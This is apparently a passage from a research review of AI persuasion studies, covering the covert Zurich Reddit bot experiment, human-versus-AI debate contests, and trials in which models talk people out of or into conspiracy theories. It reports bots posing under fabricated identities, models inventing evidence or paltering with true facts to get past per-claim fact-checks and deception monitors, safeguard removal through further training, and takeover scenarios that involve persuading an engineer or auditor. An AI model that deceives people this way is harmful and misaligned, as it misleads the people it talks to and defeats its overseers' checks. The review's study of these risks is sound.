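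The software first dropped any post that couldn't be answered with knowledge from before 2024, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post. A personalized reply also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. A "community aligned" reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that won deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content before an account posted it.

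Some of the bots used made-up identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that claimed to be a Black man and criticised Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The Zurich team reported that 18 percent of personalized replies won a delta, as did 17 percent of generic replies and 9 percent of community-aligned ones, compared with just under 3 percent of human comments. The accounts collected 137 deltas in all, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The team also placed its personalized bots in the 99th percentile of the forum's users and wrote that this was close to the persuasiveness that experts link to existential risk from AI.

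The comparison with humans can't support a claim that large. The team randomly assigned posts among the three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. The human figure comes from the direct replies that forum users happened to write, many presumably in a minute or so, and each competed with the other replies to the same post. Each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16, and the software had screened the posts. A person who drafted 16 answers and posted the strongest would probably also do better than the average user.

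Excluding deleted posts may also have inflated the AI's results. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded every post that was later deleted, and people who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds. If none of them had been persuaded, and deletions were spread evenly across the three kinds of reply, the generic and personalized rates would fall to about 8 percent and the community-aligned rate to about 4. All three would still be above the human rate, but the highest would be about three times that rate instead of six. It is also unclear from the summary how the team treated deleted posts when it calculated the human rate.

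The team reported that the bots' lead survived a correction for how soon after a post each comment appeared, since early comments are more likely to get the author's attention. It also compared the bots with experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and put the personalized bots in the 98th percentile of that group. But the expert comparison has the same selection problems, and it doesn't separate good arguments from false biographies. Someone who says he has lived through the thing under discussion may win a delta because readers believe him. University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not account for other bots and trolls on the forum or for how its reward system works. Deltas are also given publicly on a forum that encourages them, and nobody asked the recipients weeks later what they thought.

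The experiment shows that AI-written comments could win deltas from people who hadn't signed up for a study. The comparison among the three kinds of AI reply is better evidence than the comparison with humans, because the three kinds were randomly assigned. Generic and personalized replies did about equally well, with heavily overlapping intervals, so guessing at the poster's identity had little detectable benefit. The model trained on winning comments did worse than the models without that training.

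The results never went through peer review. In April 2025 the forum's moderators told users about the experiment and asked the university to block publication. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that telling people would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but refused to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion on the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented.

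Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university then announced that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish and that it would review how it had assessed the project. The covert design made the experiment realistic, but it also kept the full data and methods from reaching referees, who might have asked for a fairer human comparison.

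### Why the meta-analyses found no difference

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guanxiong Huang and Sai Wang found no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but given its date, it could include little or no work on large language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only those models and reached the same result. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 of a standard deviation, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is less than half a point in the models' favour, and about two points at the top of the interval.

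Hölbling and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against Salvi's and Liu's findings than it looks, because it averages both of those experiments with much earlier and quite different work. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12, participants read one fixed message instead of having a conversation. Two measured how effective readers thought a vaccination message was, not whether it changed their minds.

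The human side of the average is just as mixed. It includes crowd workers with no special training, the covert propagandists in the study by Goldstein and colleagues, a public health authority, and the campaign material in Chen and colleagues' trial on immigration policy. That trial, in which a chatbot did about as well as the campaign, accounts for nearly half of the meta-analysis's participants. The meta-analysis therefore estimates how AI of several generations compares with human persuaders of very different skill. It doesn't estimate whether a current model can out-argue an ordinary person in a chat.

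Hölbling and colleagues put little weight on the average, because they estimate that 76 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. When they analysed the model, format and topic together, AI did better against people in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But they were fitting five explanatory variables to 12 data points, and they warn that the pattern may be due to chance. In the same analysis, GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe and supports their warning.

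The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in those studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early that year. Most large experiments on AI conversation came later, but few included a human persuader. The main exception is the 2026 contest by Hackenburg and colleagues, who matched newer models against both paid members of the public and professionals.

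## Does an AI out-persuade trained and professional persuaders?

IBM began building Project Debater in 2012 to debate a human champion live. The system had several components rather than being a single language model. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, predicted what the opponent might say, and fitted the pieces into a template for each speech. In February 2019 it argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European university champion. Natarajan won by drawing more of the audience to his side. But 79 percent of the audience had favoured subsidies before the debate, so the machine could win over at most 21 percent of the room, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 percent.

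The IBM team also ran a fairer test, in which crowd workers rated opening speeches on 78 topics from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system and close to expert human debaters, though still significantly below them. Noam Slonim, who led the project, called its results "still somewhat inferior on average" in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. The system did best when its archive had plenty of material on the topic. In a separate set of debates, its speeches totalled 1,496 words on the topics where it scored well and 793 on those where it scored badly.

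*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose language model that Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each had six turns. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model performed about as well as the humans, winning 51.2 percent of the time and ranking sixth among the 21 debaters on average score. It scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

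A hundred debates are too few to establish much about a win rate so close to half. The 95 percent interval would run from about 41 to 61 percent if the five judges of a debate always agreed, and from about 47 to 56 percent if they judged independently. The judges' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a human, but they may have picked that side because it had moved them.

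In both tests, bystanders judged a contest between two other parties, whereas a persuasive chatbot has to persuade the voter or employee it is talking to.

### Matching experts against newer models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that situation between October 2025 and May 2026. They published a first version in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and have since revised and retitled it. In Studies 1 to 3, each persuadee rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a live chat. In the chat, either a model or a human argued for the proposal, or the persuadee had a neutral chat with a model as the active control. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, and persuadees could end them after the second turn.

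The AI persuaders, which varied by study, were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments.

The first group of human persuaders was a sample of Prolific workers chosen to represent the British population. The researchers had also held a tournament to find ordinary people who were good at persuasion. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 other Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations on the same platform, and only the most persuasive advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1.

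The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international debating event, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. For Study 3, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

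Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, set so that a persuader exactly as effective as the AI would receive £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
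| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
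| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. Selecting the best humans clearly helped, since the tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than the random laypeople. Years of competitive debating added perhaps another point, which is within the margin of error, and the canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners despite their experience. Before coaching, the world-class debaters were closer in persuasiveness to the random laypeople than to the AI.

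The AI also got more people to change sides. Among persuadees who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human persuaders. Some of them would have changed their answer after a neutral chat too. The AI's average lead was larger among people who started out more opposed. It was about 9 points for people whose first rating was a quarter of the way up the range, and about 4 points for those three quarters of the way up. This is partly to be expected, since people who already agree have less room to move.

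### Could one gifted person beat the AI?

Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person in Studies 1 and 2. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 coached debaters each have one from before the coaching and one from after it. All were below the AI's average effect of 13.9 points in those two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

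These estimates are imprecise because each person held few conversations, averaging about eight for random laypeople and 18 for uncoached debaters. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers (an invented but plausible figure), the average of 18 conversations has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{18} \approx 4.7$ points. That is about as large as the AI's lead over the debaters, so some people would look exceptionally persuasive by luck. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a standard method that moves each person's estimate towards their group's average, and moves it further when there is less data. The method would also lower the estimate for someone who really was exceptionally persuasive.

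When they reran the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's in a one-sided test. About 16 would be by chance if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI, so the three are weak evidence of exceptional talent. But the evidence that nobody beat the AI is stronger for the groups than for any single person, and a sample of 275 might miss a rare persuader who could match it.

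The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of persuadees that the researchers examined.

### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying AI systems that beat them. To find out whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers invited the debaters back for Study 2, and 43 of the 56 came. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed them their earlier conversations, how far each had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued the same issues again.

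After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 percent longer messages and made about 54 percent more fact-checkable claims, though still fewer than five per conversation, compared with about 37 for the AI. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 2.5 points better, so the experiment doesn't show that coaching helped.

The gap between the debaters and the AI appears to narrow after coaching, from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 comes from Study 1 alone, so it is a better starting point for judging the coaching than the 4.6 in the table, which pools all three studies. Since the debaters themselves gained about one point, some of the narrowing probably came from other differences between the studies, such as the absence of the 13 debaters who didn't return.

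Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap with AI. That is fair for eight hours of training, but longer training might do more, since professional chess and Go players study with computers for years. Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

### Weak points in the comparison

The rules of the chat suited the AI. Human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply or paste text, so debaters who had spent eight hours on research had to retype whatever they wanted to use from it. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their rules may have slowed people down. A campaign that persuades people by text message would give its staff prepared answers to paste in, and a human team with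 a good library of them might do better than these debaters did, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

The AI also had better information about what persuades people. Its instructions were based on experiments with tens of thousands of British Prolific users, who answered the same kind of questions on the same scale. The tournament winners learned only whether they had advanced to the next round, and the debaters had no information about how persuasive they were until the coaching. Canvassers presumably learn mostly by talking to people, and had to adapt those skills to typing.

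The data offer little evidence that the human persuaders relied too much on facts, the AI's strength, and would have done better with warmth. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

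The researchers never asked persuadees to guess whether their partner was human, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. Some probably suspected that they were talking to an AI. Persuadees rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like, on a 0–100 scale, when it wrote short messages at human speed. It is unclear whether suspecting an AI would make people easier or harder to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards its position, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But people might react differently if, instead of reading a label, they learned that a machine was trying to win them over to a cause that served someone's interests.

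In Studies 1 and 2, people who talked with a human were also more likely to leave before answering the final questions than people who talked with an AI. Overall, between 4 and 5 percent of matched persuadees dropped out. If those who left a human partner were mostly unpersuaded, their absence inflates the human average, and the AI's true lead is larger than the published one. If the humans were winning them over, the published lead is too large.

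The researchers handled this by calculating Lee bounds, which give the range of possible effects under the most extreme assumptions about who left. Suppose, with invented figures, that 96 of every 100 people finish with the AI and 94 with a human. The method discards the AI group's extra finishers, about 2 percent of that group, first assuming they were its most persuaded members and then assuming they were its least persuaded. If the discarded 2 percent had each ended 60 points above the group's average, removing them would lower the AI's effect by about 1.3 points. With the real data, the AI's lead over the humans stayed above zero even under the assumption least favourable to it.

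Dropouts are a smaller problem than the people who never signed up. All the persuadees were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Many came back for several, although the AI also led in their first session. Tadepalli (2026), in a blog post titled *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies, but denies that this carries over to the real world, because an AI can't make people listen. The human persuaders' audience was also paid to listen, so the comparison may be fair even if both they and the AI would do far worse with people who weren't.

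Fatigue can't explain the gap, because human persuaders often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective. The data also fit badly with the idea that the people being persuaded were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. They would have had little reason to keep that up, yet a small part of the AI's lead was still measurable in a follow-up months later.

The researchers published the data behind their statistics, so outsiders can rerun the analysis, but they can read only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share the rest, because the conversations often contain personal information and because records of which arguments worked could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other debaters therefore can't use the full set to judge whether the champions argued as well as they usually do.

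### The persuaders nobody tested

Hackenburg and colleagues list salespeople, negotiators and politicians as groups that might do better than the ones they recruited. Of the groups they did recruit, the canvassers are the closest to people who persuade for a living, and the AI beat them again in a fourth experiment, on raising money for a charity that the canvassers' firm had long worked for. But debaters mostly learn to win over judges, and 19 canvassers from one firm can't represent all professional salespeople and negotiators.

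Every persuader in the experiments was also a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. Much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and the researchers warn that the AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. An AI could gain some of that trust by talking to the same person for months, but a single 14-minute conversation doesn't test this either.

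Speech might favour humans more than typing does, particularly in a courtroom or a negotiation, where a speaker's standing and physical presence matter. The evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and another in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Speech would also slow the AI down, since people take in spoken words at a limited rate, and much of its advantage in text seems to depend on how much it writes.

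Takeover schemes that depend on persuading only one engineer or one auditor need another benchmark. The contest didn't include con artists, who are the human experts at talking someone into handing over a password, or an auditor's longtime colleagues, who are probably best placed to persuade the auditor.

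## Can an AI talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, or into them?

Conspiracy theories attribute events to secret plots by powerful people, and belief in them has a reputation for resisting evidence. Psychologists often argue that the belief satisfies needs, such as a need for certainty or control, that facts would do little to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed a simpler reason why corrections usually fail. Committed believers know a great deal about their theory, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence, so a standard rebuttal leaves much of what convinced them unanswered. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons.

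The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to three rounds of conversation with the model, either about their theory or about an unrelated subject. For conversations about the theory, the researchers gave the model the person's reasons and rating and told it to talk the person out of the theory. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took about eight minutes on average.

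In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further among people who discussed their theory with the AI than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). Participants had first rated a list of 15 well-known theories, which might have inflated the beliefs they reported, so the second experiment left the list out. The effect was then 12.3 points. In both experiments, the conversation reduced people's initial belief by about a fifth, and the reduction in the first experiment was still there two months later.

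Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The effect was smaller for people who called the theory highly important to them, and only about 6 points for those who chose the highest level of importance, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, calls the study an important step forward in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, but thinks the needs behind the beliefs remain. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it.

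The conversations also weakened beliefs that the model had not discussed. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points among people who had talked about their own theory. The model seems to have done this with accurate arguments. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of its claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

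*Science*, which published the study, warned readers in 2026 about problems in it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The other figures here come from the original article, so the corrected ones may differ slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

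### Facts, or the machine that delivers them

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what makes it persuasive. Most of the changes made little difference. The researchers concluded that the key ingredient was relevant facts and evidence, which fits the Canadian and Polish election experiments, where models that had to argue without facts lost most of their effect.

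*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested another possibility, that people take correction better from a machine than from a person. The model still reduced belief when it was presented as a human expert. The preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, reports a sample of 955 people, some of whom had described an unfounded belief that involved no conspiracy.

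*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, a separate team based mainly at Radboud University in the Netherlands, goes further, concluding that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues seemed to suggest the opposite, but participants could only guess whether their opponent was an AI.

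The method works with models other than OpenAI's and on different kinds of theory. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 people and found that the conversations reduced belief even in theories with centuries of prejudice behind them.

### Theories about events a week old

A language model has an advantage in countering old conspiracy theories, because its training data contain decades of investigations and rebuttals. It has no such record for a theory about last week's news. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether models could reduce belief in such new theories after two attacks, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie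 Kirk in September 2025. They collected data from 472 Americans 3 to 11 days after the first attack and from 1,042 Americans 6 to 8 days after the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views of the event.

The models were versions of Google's Gemini, and both events had happened after their training, so the researchers wrote a summary of news reports into the model's instructions. It separated confirmed facts, rumours that investigators had disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. The model had no other information about the event in the Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web to check facts. Even so, in 34 conversations the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

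Half the participants talked to the model about their theory, a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, and a quarter discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the pet conversation, the conversation about the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact sheet did. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* repeats an estimate that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. Small errors could change that ratio a lot, because the fact sheet reduced belief by only about one point.

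So the fact sheet did little, even though facts seemed to be the main reason the earlier conversations worked. The sheet was the same for everyone, whereas the model addressed each person's particular reasons. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model also used fewer factual arguments than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while evidence was missing, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. The experiment didn't randomly assign these strategies, so it doesn't show which of them worked.

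The effect was roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study, but the samples and models also differed. Trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points in the Kirk experiment but didn't measurably rise in the Trump experiment, where officials had barely offered one.

Costello and colleagues also tested whether talking to the model protected people against later conspiracy theories. When a second gunman was caught near Trump two months after the first attack, people who had talked to the model about the first attack had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, people who had talked to the model about Kirk's death did not differ significantly from people who had not when asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. This follow-up deserves more weight because it was larger and preregistered.

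In these experiments, the researchers chose both the facts and the side the model argued for. If one of the events had really been a conspiracy, the same instructions would have made the model argue against the truth, and the researchers can only hope that it would have failed to persuade people.

### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief between 25 and 75. Software then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Limiting the study to unsure people kept the two groups comparable, since firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion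 of the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the safety research group FAR.AI had trained further to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard model but told it to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. The fourth compared four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

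| Model | Permission to invent evidence | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | Yes | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | Yes | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard | No | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
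| Grok 4 | Yes | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o had permission to lie, the size of its effect did not differ significantly between talking people into a conspiracy theory and talking them out of one. The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 percent of conversations. The newer models had larger effects, but they wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o and were tested on separately recruited participants. Among the newer models, the ones that lied more were not more persuasive. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more.

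These experiments had no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. But a study republished by Brewminate found that people's belief softened once they were asked to reflect on it, with or without a chatbot. If that happened here too, the model would look better at debunking theories than it was and worse at promoting them, so the lack of a control group probably doesn't exaggerate the danger.

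In the first two experiments, people also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and its information as newer than the debunking model's, and found it less adversarial. This may be partly because it agreed with them, since they had picked theories they already partly believed. But in an analysis pooling all four experiments, the debunking model got higher ratings, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

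### An instruction to argue only with the truth

Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely affected its success at debunking them. It failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

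Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to these failures to argue the assigned side, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the truthful model did argue for the theory, it had about 64 percent of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. The other conversations then pull the average down to about 4.6:

$$0.85 \times 7.6 + 0.15 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.3$$

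By this rough calculation, a little over half of the drop came from the model having to argue honestly, and the rest came from conversations in which it changed sides.

The effect persisted because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can pick out suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, and place true claims side by side so that people draw a false conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. In the first two experiments, conversations in the top quarter for accuracy still raised belief by about 11 points. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would find little wrong, and Costello and colleagues expect software that monitors AI systems for deception to have the same difficulty. If an AI passed its developers' checks on each statement, that wouldn't show it was being honest.

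The researchers compared the truth-only instruction with results from separate samples, and the third sample was about 11 years younger on average than the second. They also didn't preregister the third experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory. Within that experiment, debunking was clearly more effective than promoting, and this comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two sides.

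OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had been given such an instruction, although the researchers had said it could invent evidence. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In most of the others, it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Fewer than 4 percent of its claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok each complied in at least 88 percent of conversations.

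### Undoing the damage

If a model had tried to convince someone of a theory, the researchers told that person after the final ratings that they had probably been exposed to false claims. These participants then had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o with the full transcript rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief dropped 19.2 points from its raised level and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended about 3 points below the start.

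This shows that people drop a new conspiracy belief once they learn how they came by it, at least within minutes. But the conditions for correcting them were close to ideal. The corrector knew who had been misled, could read everything the misleading model had written, and had the person's attention straight away. After a real campaign of private conversations, only the campaign might have the transcripts, and the people affected might never learn they had been misled.

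Warning people beforehand avoids some of these problems. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election. Some first read a short AI-written warning that explained why an election rumour was false. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the news site Breitbart. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people without the warning and fell slightly among those with it. The protection was smaller a week later. The experiment also tested the warning only against a fixed article, whereas a chatbot could respond to whatever the reader had learned from the warning.

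### Does the truth have an advantage?

The GPT-4o results suggest that true claims are not inherently more persuasive than false ones. People can't check a dozen or more specific claims during a conversation of a few minutes, so invented evidence can persuade them as well as real evidence.

Debunking caused more very large shifts in belief than promoting a conspiracy theory did. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people the model tried to talk out of a theory moved 40 points or more towards its side, compared with 7 percent of those it tried to convince. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in the changes that matter most, but part of the gap could come from the 100-point scale. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can rise by only 30.

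In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting the theory, it rose by at most 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs. But that wouldn't hinder an AI that needs a few people to believe something and keep quiet about it.

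The results from GPT-5.2 and the truth-only instruction support a second reading, that developers can give truth an advantage by making models that refuse to mislead. This is compatible with the first reading, which is about listeners rather than models. An instruction to be truthful protects people only while whoever writes the instructions chooses to include it. Training a model to refuse, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2, is a stronger protection, because the refusal held up even when the instructions permitted lying. But FAR.AI's version of GPT-4o shows that further training can remove safeguards, and a misaligned AI might not respect either its instructions or a trained refusal.

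All the participants in the reverse experiments started undecided, which probably made them easier to move in both directions. The 2024 experiments showed that a model can weaken the beliefs of people who already hold a theory. None of these experiments tested whether a model can convince people who firmly reject a theory, and anyone who has spent years thinking about a question may be much harder to mislead. But many people would start undecided on a question that few have considered, such as whether a new AI system should get more access to a company's computers.

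## Do bigger models persuade better, and how much does further training add?

The newer models in Costello and colleagues' last experiment talked people into conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had, but newer models differ from older ones in more than one way. They are usually bigger, meaning they have more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and their developers train them differently. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for example by teaching it to answer questions helpfully.

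If persuasiveness comes mostly from size, only a few rich companies can build the most persuasive models, and outsiders can roughly forecast how persuasive those models will be from the computing power used to train them. If it comes mostly from post-training, a model could become much more persuasive from one update to the next, and people with little money might be able to make a small model about as persuasive.

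### One message at a time

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared static messages from 24 models. The smallest had about 70 million parameters, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works. In the experiment, described in the preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the models wrote 720 messages on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read a model's message, a message written by the researchers, or nothing, and then gave their opinion on an issue.

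The researchers gave each open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. They also included two leading commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which their developers had already post-trained.

In the study, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters ($1.26 \times \ln 10$). Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds about 2.9 points, and gaining another 2.9 takes a model with 700 billion, so each additional parameter adds less as models grow.

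Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the leading models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Claude 3 Opus did not do significantly better than a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. But on the study's fitted line, a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, which is half the average effect, so "barely" understates the gain from size.

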